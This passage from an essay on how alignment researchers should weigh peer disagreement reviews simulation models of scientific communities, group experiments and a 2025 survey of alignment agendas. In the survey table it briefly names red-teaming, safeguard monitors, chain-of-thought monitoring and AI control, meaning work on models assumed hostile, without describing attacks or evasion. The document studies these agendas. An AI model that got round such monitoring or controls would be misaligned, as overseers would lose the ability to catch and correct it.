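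*The Mix Matters* (Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, 2025) objects that the two groups differ in more than their attitude to colleagues. Conciliators give a new measurement a weight of 10%, while steadfast scientists give it 50%. We can work out the effect of each difference from the updating rule. The figures below are for 25 scientists whose measurements are off by up to 0.2.

| Scientists | α | Rounds needed to halve an initial error | Typical error in the long run |
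|---|---|---|---|
| Steadfast (Douven's version) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.067 |
| Conciliating | 0.5 | 1 | 0.060 |
| Steadfast | 0.9 | 7 | 0.026 |
| Conciliating (Douven's version) | 0.9 | 7 | 0.012 |

When both groups use the same α, conciliators are as fast as steadfast scientists and more accurate. They were slower in Douven's comparison only because they gave new measurements so little weight. Justin and colleagues reran the simulation with α set to 0.5 for everyone and also found no disadvantage to conciliating.

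Justin and colleagues also object that Douven's scientists ignore how much evidence they already have. Suppose a steadfast scientist starts at 0.5 and measures 0.5 three times and then 0.9. She moves to 0.7, although her four measurements average 0.6. When they gave the scientists a memory and a more realistic kind of measurement error, the steadfast ones became less erratic and the gap in accuracy narrowed.

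We couldn't use even a corrected version of the model to decide what an alignment researcher should work on, because the scientists in it don't choose what to study. Each one receives a new measurement of the same quantity in every round, whatever she believes, so deferring to peers has no effect on which lines of work continue. Douven and Kelp argue that science needs a temporary diversity of views, and that scientists would lose it if they suspended judgment whenever peers disagreed. But the field would then lose its diversity of work only if scientists always worked on the ideas they believed.

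### Three rules for belief and three for work

Justin and colleagues added a step to each round of Zollman's bandit model. After updating on the results, the scientists tell one another what success rate they now expect from each method, and they respond by one of three rules:

- **Steadfastness.** The scientist ignores her colleagues' expectations, as in Zollman's model.
- **Belief conciliation.** She adopts the group's average. Three scientists who expect 48%, 50% and 55% all move to 51%.
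- **Resilience conciliation.** She keeps her expectation but becomes easier to persuade, by treating it as if it came from fewer trials. The number of trials she removes is 10,000 times the sum of her differences from her colleagues. If her expectation rests on 3,000 trials and two colleagues each differ from her by one percentage point, she removes 200 and carries on as if she had 2,800.

Resilience conciliation suits a scientist whose colleagues disagree with her in different directions, because she has learned that she may have made a mistake but not which way to revise her view.

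There are also three rules for choosing what to test, which Justin and colleagues call zetetic norms, from the Greek word for inquiry:

- **Myopic choice.** The scientist tests whichever method she expects to succeed more often.
- **Exploration.** She does the same, except that in each round there is a 0.5% chance that she tests the other method.
- **Inertia.** She stays with her current method until the other has looked better to her for ten rounds.

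Justin and colleagues simulated every combination for groups of 3 to 12 scientists in which everyone sees everyone else's results. The two methods succeed with probability 0.501 and 0.500, and each scientist runs 1,000 tests a round. The α and β of each starting belief are drawn between 1 and 250, so a starting belief can count for as many as 500 imaginary trials. Each setting gets 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds, and a run succeeds only if the whole group ends up on the better method.

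### Why conciliation hurts myopic scientists

When the scientists choose myopically, both kinds of conciliators find the better method significantly less often than steadfast scientists do.

For example, suppose that in the first round five of ten scientists test each method, so each method has 5,000 trials, and the better one comes out half a percentage point behind. Luck at least this bad happens about 27% of the time. If the scientists are steadfast, they still disagree, because their starting beliefs still affect what they think. About 36% of them will have started out favoring the better method strongly enough to still prefer it. So three or four of the ten keep testing it, and all ten see the results. As the trials accumulate, the starting beliefs matter less and the disagreement fades.

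If the ten average their expectations instead, their starting beliefs mostly cancel out, and the group has only about a 12% chance of still favoring the better method. Otherwise all ten move to the worse one in the second round, and nobody is left using the better method to discover the mistake.

Resilience conciliators respond to disagreement only by becoming less sure of their own beliefs. They treat those beliefs as resting on fewer trials, so new results override their starting beliefs sooner. Because they all see the same results, they soon think alike, and the group can also lose its diversity, even though its members don't copy one another.

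### Exploring and waiting

With a 0.5% chance of trying the other method, conciliators do as well as steadfast scientists.

This is very little exploration. In a group of ten who all prefer the same method, nobody tests the other one in about 95% of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, though, the group would run about 500,000 trials of it. If the better method's early results were unlucky, these trials gradually correct the estimate, and the group can switch. But 500,000 is only a quarter of the trials needed to tell methods this close apart with confidence, and at most group sizes some runs still failed. Justin and colleagues kept the chance of exploring low on purpose, because with more exploration almost any group would succeed and the rules for belief could hardly make a difference.

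Inertia also helps, though less evenly. With a wait of ten rounds, both steadfast scientists and conciliators do better than under myopic choice, but the steadfast ones keep their lead. With a wait of 50 rounds, ten conciliators succeed in 93.1% of runs and ten steadfast scientists in 95.7%. The difference is small but probably not due to chance, and it shrinks further as the wait gets longer.

Waiting works because scientists keep using a method after they have stopped preferring it. Five scientists who stay with a method for 50 rounds test it 250,000 times, even if all ten scientists in the group think it is worse. After that many trials of each method, there is a 24% chance that the worse one has the better results, compared with 46% after a single round of 5,000 trials each. But once everybody has left a method, inertia keeps them from returning to it. Explorers always go back occasionally,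 which is probably why exploring closes the gap between the two groups and a short wait doesn't.

### Keeping two numbers

Each scientist in this model has only one expectation for each method. A steadfast scientist's expectation is her independent impression, as in Zollman's model. A conciliator who averages replaces her impression with an all-things-considered credence. The alignment researcher has kept both her 60% and her 20%, so she can believe the average and choose her work by her impression. None of the nine combinations represents a researcher who does this.

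We don't need another simulation to work out how a group of such people would do. They would consult the same impressions as steadfast, myopic scientists, so they would choose the same tests, see the same results, and find the better method just as often. Their averages would affect only what they believed and how they would bet. So when steadfast scientists outperform conciliators in this model, it doesn't follow that a field needs people to believe their own impressions, since working from them is enough.

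| What the researcher does | Closest combination in the model | How the group does |
|---|---|---|
| Works by her own impression, whatever she believes | Steadfast and myopic | Better than groups that defer in both belief and work |
| Defers in both belief and work | Conciliating and myopic | Worse than groups that work by their impressions |
| Defers in belief, sometimes tests what looks worse | Conciliating and exploring | As well as steadfast explorers |

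The comparison with real researchers is loose, however. The scientists in the model see all the data and disagree only because they start with different, randomly assigned beliefs, so a colleague's opinion contains no information about which method is better. Real researchers usually defer to someone because that person may have seen evidence they haven't or found a mistake in their reasoning. The model leaves out these benefits, so it probably makes conciliation look worse than it is. In the simulations by Hallgren and colleagues, where some agents had evidence that others lacked, sharing verdicts helped.

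Exploring is also much easier in the model than in a real field. A simulated scientist can run 1,000 tests of an unpopular method and return to her usual one in the next round, but an alignment researcher can't learn much about an agenda by working on it one day in every 200. Justin and colleagues acknowledge that equipment makes exploring extremely expensive in parts of physics, and that doctors may have ethical reasons not to test a treatment they think inferior. Wu and O'Connor's alternative, keeping a few people on the neglected option, would take only one person in a field of 200, but the field would still need someone to take that role.

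### Rational members, irrational groups

Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks named the general problem in 2011. Their independence thesis is that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals can form a rational one. Justin and colleagues suggest that their myopic scientists illustrate both possibilities. Conciliators respond sensibly to disagreement but often fail as a group, while steadfast scientists arguably respond badly but do better as a group.

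The example depends on judging the scientists only by how they form beliefs. Myopic conciliators also have a rule for choosing work, and it is a poor one if they want the group to find the better method. They stop testing an option as soon as it falls slightly behind, although they would lose little by continuing to test it. If we count this as a failure of rationality, the fault is in how the members choose their work, and they can fix it without believing anything unreasonable.

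In 2013 De Cruz and De Smedt defended steadfastness with a case from paleontology. Researchers on the Indonesian island of Flores had found the remains of a tiny human relative in 2003, about a meter tall and with a brain about a third the size of ours. Some scientists assigned the remains to a new species, *Homo floresiensis*, while others thought they came from modern humans with a growth disorder. De Cruz and De Smedt argue that the scientists did better to keep disagreeing than to suspend judgment. The disagreement led them to look for new evidence and re-examine the existing evidence and their own assumptions, and a theory's opponents noticed facts that didn't fit it and that its supporters had overlooked.

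Justin and colleagues reply that looking for evidence and scrutinizing assumptions are actions, not beliefs. A paleontologist who thought each explanation equally likely could have measured the bones just as carefully, and not knowing the answer would have given her good reason to. The case does show that people who disagreed did useful work. To show that they had to believe their own side, De Cruz and De Smedt would need to compare them with scientists who took sides only in their research.

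In *Rational Endorsement* (2018), the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that inquiry benefits from researchers who are committed advocates of their theories, but that widespread disagreement makes it hard for them to justify believing those theories. He thinks they should endorse them instead. Someone who endorses a theory develops it and defends it against objections, and she can do both while suspending judgment on whether it is true. She may also base her endorsement partly on reasons that have no bearing on the theory's truth, such as how few other people are working on it. An alignment researcher could endorse B in this sense and still bet at 20%. She should tell her readers this, because they might otherwise mistake her advocacy for belief and count it as evidence.

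Continental drift shows what can happen when a field treats disbelief as a reason to stop work. In a lecture on *Scientific Disagreements* (2026), Šešelja reports that Arthur Holmes proposed a solution in the late 1920s to the theory's main problem, which was explaining how continents could move. She and Erik Weber had earlier argued that drift was worth pursuing given the arguments available at the time. But a number of North American earth scientists dismissed it as futile, some with ridicule, and research on it largely stopped for about thirty years. Šešelja argues that scientists in a reasonable disagreement have a duty to treat the rival view as a serious challenge and to keep exchanging criticism with its supporters. Journal editors and conference organizers, for instance, shouldn't exclude people for belonging to the other camp. Without such tolerance, a researcher who explores may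 find, as Lykoudis did, that nobody will look at her results.

### Working on what one doubts

A practical objection is that people may work less well on an agenda they expect to fail. The philosopher P. D. Magnus suggested in 2014 that agnostic scientists might not pursue their programs vigorously enough, and that their community might do better if the scientists fully embraced their programs' assumptions.

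Douven and Kelp offer some historical support, using an example from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In the early nineteenth century, William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Many measurements contradicted him. He and his followers blamed experimental error, and in trying to eliminate it they developed important new techniques. Douven and Kelp suggest that ignoring contrary evidence can keep a scientist motivated to improve a theory that is false but close to the truth. Prout's followers did persist, but a chemist who merely thought the proposal deserved a proper test would also have wanted purer samples and better measurements, so we can't tell from this example how much their belief contributed.

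Bi and colleagues (2016) found that overconfident people persist longer at solving problems. They attributed this to people believing they could do the task, not to finding it attractive. If that is right, a researcher who doubts B could still persist as long as she is confident in her own skill. But the study concerns confidence in oneself, and a scientist who trusts her technique may still lose heart if she thinks her theory is wrong.

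Disagreement might also motivate people. *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion* (Bonomi, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which a worker puts in more effort early on when her coworkers are more pessimistic about their shared technology. For a given average level of optimism, a team's expected output therefore rises with the disagreement among its members. This favors steadfastness, because colleagues who averaged their beliefs would lose this motivation. But the result is derived for idealized workers, and a researcher who defers in belief while working from her own impression might feel a similar wish to prove something to her colleagues.

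Warren and Marshall began studying the bacteria before they were convinced that bacteria caused ulcers, which counts against the objection. But one case can't establish how people usually behave, and nobody seems to have compared how well scientists work on theories they believe with how well they work on theories they doubt.

If the objection is right and a doubter gets only half as much done, the group in the simulation could make up for this by raising the chance of exploring from 0.5% to 1%. Even doubled, exploration would take up very little of the group's effort. This would work less well for an agenda that yields nothing until several people have worked hard on it for years.

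More seriously, doubters may produce misleading results. A researcher who expects an agenda to fail may give up on an experiment too soon, much as the staff of Warren and Marshall's laboratory threw plates away before anything had grown. Her colleagues would then count her failure as evidence against the agenda. Believers may instead explain away failures that they should take seriously. This is a reason to choose an explorer whose own impression favors the neglected agenda, even if she has deferred in belief. The researcher whose own impression is 60% can probably see what a fair test of B would require, and her deferred belief of 20% may help her recognize when B has failed it.

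### The price to the individual

Arrangements that help a group can also seem unfair to its members. Steadfast, myopic groups do better than conciliating ones, so a field might want its researchers to ignore their colleagues' opinions. A researcher who did so would help others but hold less accurate beliefs than she could have. Barry (2024) raises the broader worry that the conditions that make groups good at producing knowledge conflict with those that make individuals intellectually virtuous.

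In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust considers whether a person can reasonably keep a way of judging evidence that she thinks is inferior. The philosopher David Lewis had argued that there is something unstable about this. If a consumer magazine rated a rival as the better buy and itself as unacceptable, its readers could no longer fully trust it. Similarly, a person who thinks another available way of judging evidence is better seems to have reason to adopt it.

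Daoust replies with the example of a permanent jury. Its 99 members weigh evidence in different ways, see the same evidence in each trial, and vote without discussing the case. If each juror is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right about 98% of the time. Each juror therefore knows that the jury's method is better than her own, but she can't easily adopt it. If it takes five minutes to work out what one juror's standards imply, she would need 495 minutes to go through all 99. And if the jurors all switched to the standards of their single best member, they would all make that member's mistakes, and the majority would be no more reliable than one person. The jury's reliability therefore depends on its members keeping their own standards, even though these are worse than the jury's method. Daoust concludes that people with limited time and ability may keep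 standards they think are suboptimal in such a group. He doesn't claim that they must, or that people with unlimited abilities could do the same.

Each juror has to vote by her own standards, but once the votes are in, she can believe the majority. A researcher can likewise work from her own impression and keep her all-things-considered credence for what she believes. The field then benefits from her independent judgment without asking her to believe anything she has reason to think false. Steadfast believers, by contrast, help the group succeed but are less accurate themselves. A field makes researchers worse reasoners if it trains or rewards them to be stubborn, but not if it simply makes use of people who already are.

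Exploring loses little in the simulation, because 1,000 tests of the worse method yield on average one success fewer than 1,000 tests of the better one. But a real researcher who takes up B may spend five years on an agenda she gives a 20% chance of being the best, and publish little. The long-term grants that Wu and O'Connor recommend would reduce the harm to her career, as would credit for a well-conducted negative result.

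She may also find it hard to keep her beliefs separate from her work. If she defends an agenda every day, she may gradually come to believe in it, partly because of what she has found and partly because she has invested so much in it. This is easier to notice if she writes down her 20% before she starts, along with the results that ought to change it, and asks colleagues on other agendas how much they think the evidence has changed.

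## Simulated explorers and laboratory groups

Unlike the scientists in a bandit model, alignment researchers have no ready-made list of options to choose from. Even within one agenda, a researcher has to decide which question to ask, which models to study and how to analyze the results, and nobody has tried most of the possible combinations.

Landscape models treat research as a search over unfamiliar ground. Each point on the map is an approach, a particular combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory. Nearby points are similar approaches, and the height of a point is the value of what a scientist would learn there. She knows the height where she stands and can find out the heights of the points next to her, but she can't see the rest of the map.

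### Followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, built a map of 101 by 101 squares, or 10,201 approaches. Two hills rise from a plain where research yields nothing of value, and the scientists start at random places on the plain. They move by one of three rules:

- A follower looks at the eight squares around her. If anybody has already visited one that is higher than her own, she moves there. Otherwise she tries an unvisited square, and if there is none, she stops.
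- A maverick moves to an unvisited neighboring square, unless her last step took her downhill. In that case she steps back and turns in a random direction.
- A control ignores everyone else. She walks straight ahead, and if the ground falls, she steps back and turns.

The mavericks did far better than the others. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, after 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs but took about 6,000 rounds. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers did so in only 12% of runs.

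Weisberg and Muldoon also mixed followers and mavericks. A hundred followers explored 7% of the squares on the hills, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 15%. With 400 followers, adding ten mavericks raised it from 17% to 28%. Since the gain was greater in the larger group, they inferred that the mavericks were also helping followers to get unstuck. Assuming that being a maverick takes more resources, they concluded that a field does best with many followers and a few mavericks.

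Weisberg later tested the point about cost by making each maverick's move ten times as expensive as a follower's. He expected a mixed group to do best, but all-maverick groups still did better unless the budget was very tight.

### An error in the code

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the simulation's code and found that two of the three rules did not work as described. A follower should move to a visited square only if it is higher than her own, but the code also let her move to one of equal height. On the plain, where every square has the same height, a follower therefore kept returning to the square she had just left, indefinitely. A different fault made the controls stand still in 98% of rounds on the plain.

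With both rules repaired, 100 scientists of any type always found both peaks.

| 100 scientists of one type | Average rounds to find both peaks | Share of the hills explored after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 52 | 23% |
| Mavericks | 54 | 37% |
| Controls | 42 | 67% |

Alexander and colleagues then counted the discoveries of followers and mavericks separately. In 1,000 rounds, 100 repaired followers explored 23% of the hills on their own and 21% alongside 50 mavericks. The mixed group explored more in total, but only because of the mavericks' own discoveries. The followers in the original simulation had needed help because a programming error had trapped them.

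Mavericks still explore more of the hills than followers do, but they no longer find the peaks any faster. Controls, who ignore the other explorers, outperform both. Controls presumably reach the hills sooner than mavericks because they cross the plain in straight lines, while mavericks wander. This difference has little to do with how they treat their colleagues, so it would be rash to conclude that scientists should ignore one another.

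Alexander and colleagues distinguish between scientists working on different things and scientists having different rules for choosing what to work on. A field can have the first kind of variety without the second. To show this, they simulated scientists who all followed the same rule, which was to steer away from whoever was nearest. A hundred of them found both peaks in 41 rounds on average.

*The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) raises a different objection to Weisberg and Muldoon's model, in which it would be best if everyone sought novelty. Thoma finds it tempting to think instead that scientists who like novelty point the way to fruitful areas, which more conservative scientists then explore fully. She attributes the model's result to implausible modeling choices and presents another landscape model in which the division of labor does help, though with a restriction.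 Explorers and followers may therefore still complement each other, but this depends on how a modeler lets scientists move and what they can see.

Mavericks also depend on others' reports being correct. Alexander and colleagues point out that if an early visitor wrongly reports that a square is worthless, mavericks will avoid it and may miss a peak for a very long time. After Palmer's study of stomach tissue, a maverick would have had good reason to avoid studying bacteria.

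A maverick resembles the researcher in the opening example who works on whatever her field neglects. A control is the closest match to the researcher who follows her own impression, but the resemblance is slight, because no scientist in these models has an opinion about a square until someone has visited it.

### False peaks

Weisberg and Muldoon's hills are smooth, so anyone who keeps climbing reaches the top of one. Many problems aren't like this, because the value of one choice depends on the others. Suppose a research plan consists of three yes-or-no choices, and is worth 6 with no yeses, 4 with one, 5 with two, and 9 with three. A researcher whose plan has no yeses is on a false peak, because changing any single choice makes the plan worse.

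Her colleague has a plan with two yeses, worth 5. In each round he changes one choice at random and keeps the change if it helps, so he has a one-in-three chance per round of reaching the plan worth 9. If he hears about her plan, worth 6, before he gets there, he copies it and they are both stuck. If they don't speak for five rounds, there is an 87% chance that he has found the better plan by then, and she copies him. If there were no false peaks, talking sooner would only have saved them time.

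Lazer and Friedman simulated this in 2007 with 100 agents and plans of 20 choices, which allow more than a million combinations. If a neighbor in the network had a better plan, an agent copied it. Otherwise, the agent tried a change to its own plan. On simple problems, densely connected networks did best. On complex ones, they led at first but ended with worse solutions than sparse networks, because every agent had copied an early success.

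Researchers can also avoid this trap without hearing less from each other. One chapter of Wu's dissertation, *Those Who Know Better* (2023), compares communities whose members always adopt the best solution they can see with communities whose members adopt a randomly chosen solution that is better than their own. The second kind finds better solutions because its members don't all move to the same one.

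But copying can also be harmless or useful, depending on the landscape. Alexander and colleagues simulated agents who copied single changes that had helped somebody else, instead of whole plans. When similar plans had unrelated values, copying didn't affect how well the agents did, since a change that helped one plan might hurt another. When the values were related, copying cut the search from about 1,000 steps to fewer than 300 in one typical setting. Scientists who don't know what their landscape looks like can't tell which case they are in.

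### Groups of people

Experiments that put people in similar situations have had mixed results. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2024) reviews many of them. In one, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) found that fully connected groups did best when a problem had a single solution. When the problem also had several false peaks, groups did better in a "small-world" network, where most links are local and a few are long.

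Derex and Boyd (2016) gave groups of six a game in which players mix ingredients into a remedy for a virus. An effective recipe becomes an ingredient for later recipes, so early discoveries determine which later ones are possible. In some groups, players could always see one another's results, while others were split into subgroups with only occasional contact. None of the fully connected groups escaped the line of development it had started on, but more than half of the partly connected groups did. Their subgroups had followed different lines and could then combine the products.

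Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite. They had groups of 16 people search a map for oil over the internet, and the map had the kind of false peaks that should favor poorly connected groups. The groups did better in networks where news of a good find had fewer steps to travel. According to Smaldino and colleagues, the well-connected subjects kept trying different things, unlike simulated agents in dense networks. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) saw something similar. Their players knew what their neighbors were trying and avoided repeating it, a little like mavericks.

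In 2018 the same three researchers asked groups of three people to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Depending on the group, members saw one another's routes in every round, only in some rounds, or never. Groups with constant contact found better routes on average than groups with none, but they found the shortest route less often. Groups with intermittent contact did well on both measures. Routes improved most when people saw one another's work after a break.

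| Experiment | False peaks | Can people combine partial solutions? | Who did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason, Jones and Goldstone, simple version | None | No | Fully connected groups |
| Mason, Jones and Goldstone, complex version | Several | No | Small-world groups |
| Mason and Watts | Several | No | Better-connected groups |
| Derex and Boyd | Several | Yes | Partly separated groups |
| Bernstein, Shore and Lazer | Many | Partly, by reusing a stretch of route | Groups with intermittent contact |

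False peaks explain why separation can help at all, and combining explains why it helped so much in Derex and Boyd's game, where subgroups working along different lines each held something the others could use. Neither explains Mason and Watts's result, but how little their subjects lost by exploring might. A subject who tries a new spot on a map loses one round's score, so people may keep exploring even when they already know of a good spot. An alignment researcher who tries a new agenda can lose years, so she would be much more tempted to join a colleague's success. If this explanation is right, a well-connected field may converge faster than the experiments suggest. But the experiments differ in many other ways, so the explanation is a conjecture until somebody varies the features one at a time.

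Group size may matter too. In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) also call the experimental evidence mixed. In their bandit simulations, sparse links helped small groups, while larger groups did best with an intermediate number of links. With 48 agents, a very sparse network and a dense one both ended with an average of about 80% of agents on the better option. Most runs of the sparse network ended close to that average. In the dense network, all agents ended on the better option in about three-quarters of runs, and none did in the rest. A field should therefore prefer the sparse network if it would be unacceptable for everyone to be wrong at once.

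### Communication and deference

Nearly all of these studies vary who communicates with whom, or how often. They seldom compare independent impressions with deference, so they don't show whether the alignment researcher should work from her 60% or her 20%. The subjects saw one another's solutions and scores, which are evidence, but nobody told them that most of their colleagues, having seen the same evidence, expected their approach to fail.

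An experimenter could test this by giving each subject private clues about several options and then telling everyone what the others expect. Subjects in some groups would choose what to try by their own estimates, and those in other groups by the group's average. All of them would share their results afterward. Subjects in the cascade experiments had private clues, but they only guessed an answer and had no options to explore.

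In an older experiment, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked university students to choose the best candidate from a pool, after giving some information to all of them and some only to individuals. Most people discussed only what others had already mentioned, and the private information made no difference to which candidate they chose. Researchers, too, may not hear their colleagues' independent impressions unless they ask for them.

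### Is transient diversity the common factor?

Smaldino and colleagues think most of these findings illustrate one principle. They argue that anything that keeps a group's solutions varied for longer will improve the solution the group finally agrees on, but will also delay agreement. They find this pattern in several families of models and list eight ways to produce it, including varied starting beliefs, sparse networks, errors in copying, and reluctance to give up one's own solution.

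The argument is that the longer people hold different solutions, the more possibilities they examine and the less likely they all are to stop on a false peak. This also explains why such different remedies can have similar effects, and why those effects don't simply add up. Several studies in the review found that once something else keeps a group varied, well-connected networks do better than sparse ones. If researchers who follow their own impressions help a field by keeping it varied, a funder who supports neglected work could provide the same benefit, and a field that has one may not need the other.

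The principle is hard to test as a universal claim, though. Smaldino and colleagues accept that too much diversity can prevent agreement, so whenever a diverse group fails, the explanation could be that its diversity lasted too long. They answer Mason and Watts's result by noting that the well-connected groups stayed diverse anyway. This may well be right, but the prediction is then about diversity, which an experimenter has to measure, rather than networks, which she can set. A more testable version would state beforehand how long a group needs to stay divided on a given problem.

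The kind of diversity in a group also matters. The review cites a meta-analysis by Joshi and Roh (2009) in which only diversity of members' specialized functions was consistently associated with better team performance. Other kinds usually had no effect or a negative one. This fits the principle, which concerns the variety of solutions a group considers rather than the variety of its members.

Smaldino and colleagues list four assumptions behind the models:

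- The problem is well specified, so people can compare solutions directly.
- It is too complex for individuals to solve easily on their own.
- Everybody agrees on which solutions are better.
- The members share their goals and cooperate.

Alignment certainly meets the assumption about complexity, and it may partly meet the one about shared goals. It fits the other two poorly, because researchers disagree about what would count as a solution and may not recognize a failure.

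### Copying what only looks successful

In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) drop the assumption that scientists can see how good a theory is. Their simulated world contains patches of regular structure surrounded by noise. Between 20 and 200 scientists run 2,500 experiments in it, and each builds a theory, represented by a small neural network that predicts the results. A scientist can copy parts of a colleague's network into her own. She judges theories by how well they fit the collected data, while Louis and Dubova can also measure how well the theories fit the simulated world.

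Across 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings, the scientists overestimated how good their theories were, and the error grew as the simulated world became more complex. This happened even when they learned nothing from one another. A theory can fit the available data by matching accidental patterns in them, and a scientist with no other data can't detect this.

The simulations also varied how strongly scientists preferred to copy theories that looked successful. A stronger preference slightly improved how good the average theory looked but had almost no effect on how good it was. It improved the worst theories and made the best ones worse. Among the worst quarter of theories, the typical prediction error was 168% with no preference and 114% with a strong one. Among the best quarter, it was 68% with no preference and 88% with a strong one. A stronger preference also made the scientists'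 predictions much more alike, as Smaldino and colleagues would expect.

Louis and Dubova then used an optimizer to search for the social habits that made theories look best. The resulting settings combined a strong preference for apparent success with theories flexible enough to fit almost anything. Compared with random settings, they ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success. A field that rewarded its members for looking successful might drift in the same direction.

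Louis and Dubova compared copying the theories that look best with copying more or less at random, so their results don't show that scientists should work alone. They also warn that every scientist in a given run has the same habits, that each holds only one theory at a time, and that the results depend on how they built the simulated world. A group with mixed habits might do better than any of the uniform groups.

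Whether a field should accept this trade-off depends on whether it more needs a few excellent theories or to avoid terrible ones. Louis and Dubova say that copying apparent success suits problems where avoiding failure matters more than finding the best solution. Alignment has both kinds of problem. A field looking for a method that will work on much more capable systems needs its best ideas to be very good, and is worse off if everyone copies the agenda with the most impressive results so far. A company choosing a safety technique for a system it is about to release has more reason to avoid the worst techniques, and may sensibly copy whichever has passed the most tests elsewhere.

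## How alignment researchers are spread over research agendas

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the most thorough attempt to count the researchers on each alignment agenda, which would show whether they have crowded onto a few. The review, the third in an annual series, sorts papers and blog posts from the year to November 30, 2025 into 69 agendas. For most agendas, it also estimates the number of full-time equivalents, counting two people who each spend half their time on an agenda as one.

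| Agenda | What its researchers do | Full-time equivalents | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by training or prompting them toward better outputs | Over 500 | 43 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a trained network | 100–200 | 33 |
| Red-teaming | Attack current models to see how they fail | Over 100 | 57 |
| Capability evaluations | Test what models are able to do | Over 100 | 34 |
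| Safeguards | Surround a model with filters and monitors that block harmful behavior | Over 100 | 6 |
| Sparse coding | Break a network's internal activity into separate, interpretable features | 50–100 | 44 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior | 10–100 | 17 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Have AI produce work that comes with a formal guarantee of safety | 10–100 | 5 |
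| Control | Get useful work from models on the assumption that they are hostile | 5–50 | 22 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how minds form concepts | 1–10 | 10 |
| Scientist AI | Build AI that models the world but doesn't act in it | 1–10 | 2 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers people and AI | 3 | 6 |
| Agent foundations | Clarify basic ideas such as agency and optimization | No estimate | 10 |

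These figures are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and say they mostly captured work on problems that people can already write papers about. They list some researchers under several agendas, so the staff figures don't add up to the size of the field. A reader from AE Studio pointed out that three paper titles in the company's entry looked like a language model had invented them, although the links led to real papers. The entry now has the right titles.

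The editions are also hard to compare. The 2025 review has about 800 links and the 2024 one about 300, but Arb Research thinks the field grows by only about 20% a year. Growth at that rate would have raised 300 links to 360, so most of the increase probably comes from a more thorough search.

### People, papers and money

The 69 agendas fall under seven broad headings, and their entries list 772 outputs, counting some more than once. Of these, 29% are on studying and shaping models' behavior from the outside, 26% on interpretability (the study of networks' internal workings), and 24% on evaluations, including red-teaming. Theory and work on groups of interacting AI systems each make up 8%. Another 3% are on using AI to supervise or explain AI, and 2% are on designing systems to be safe by construction.

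Counting people gives a more lopsided picture. Arb Research estimates the staff of eight of the nine theory agendas, and the high ends of those estimates add up to 73 people. Iterative alignment alone has over 500, most of them in the teams that prepare companies' models for release. These teams publish little for their size. Safeguards work has more than 100 people and six listed outputs, while natural abstractions has at most ten people and ten outputs. A newcomer who judged the field by its papers would therefore overestimate how many people work on theory.

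The field also looks more concentrated when it is divided into broader categories. Two of the 772 outputs picked at random share an agenda less than 3% of the time but a broad heading 22% of the time. The review divides interpretability into 14 agendas but treats iterative alignment as one, even though it has far more people than any of those 14.

Another way to group agendas is by the problem they might solve. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems*, a page on the review's website, lists 24 agendas that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values. It lists six that could help with corrigibility, which means getting an AI system to accept correction or shutdown even when this conflicts with its goal. Arb Research has staff estimates for five of those six, and the high ends of those estimates add up to 45 people. The list of problems is based on one researcher's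 view of the field, and the website describes it as noncanonical.

Funding figures are harder to find, and Arb Research doesn't collect them. It does list a call for proposals in which Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million across 21 research areas, but the offer doesn't show where the money went. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the funder has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls navigating transformative AI. Neither figure is broken down by agenda.

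### How researchers come to their agendas

We can't infer why researchers work on an agenda from how many of them do. If 100 people work on reverse engineering, they may all have independently judged it promising, or most may have taken up their supervisor's agenda or one that had grant funding.

Mentors probably have the most influence on people entering the field. Applications to MATS, a program that matches early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Applicants therefore have good reason to take an interest in whatever the available mentors study. In 2024, the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described similar pressures on academics. Their joking list of reasons to work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks,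 included students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

Employers can influence what researchers work on without assigning topics. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff examined papers for unflattering implications before publication. He said this affected which projects people took on, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may not release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in a remark quoted by Arb Research that he rarely gets to tell anyone what to work on, and that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". Both accounts could be right, because researchers who choose freely may still avoid topics they expect to have trouble publishing.

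David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models. Transformer adds that some company employees have hardly more access than academics do. Even so, the belief that access requires a company job could draw researchers to companies, and so toward the questions that companies study.

Funders could concentrate researchers on a few agendas or spread them over many. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supports a range of approaches. Arb Research lists it as a funder of at least 26 of the 69 agendas, from red-teaming to the learning-theoretic agenda. But researchers whose agenda appeals to none of its grantmakers have fewer places to seek funding, and the 26 agendas may all neglect problems that the funder overlooks.

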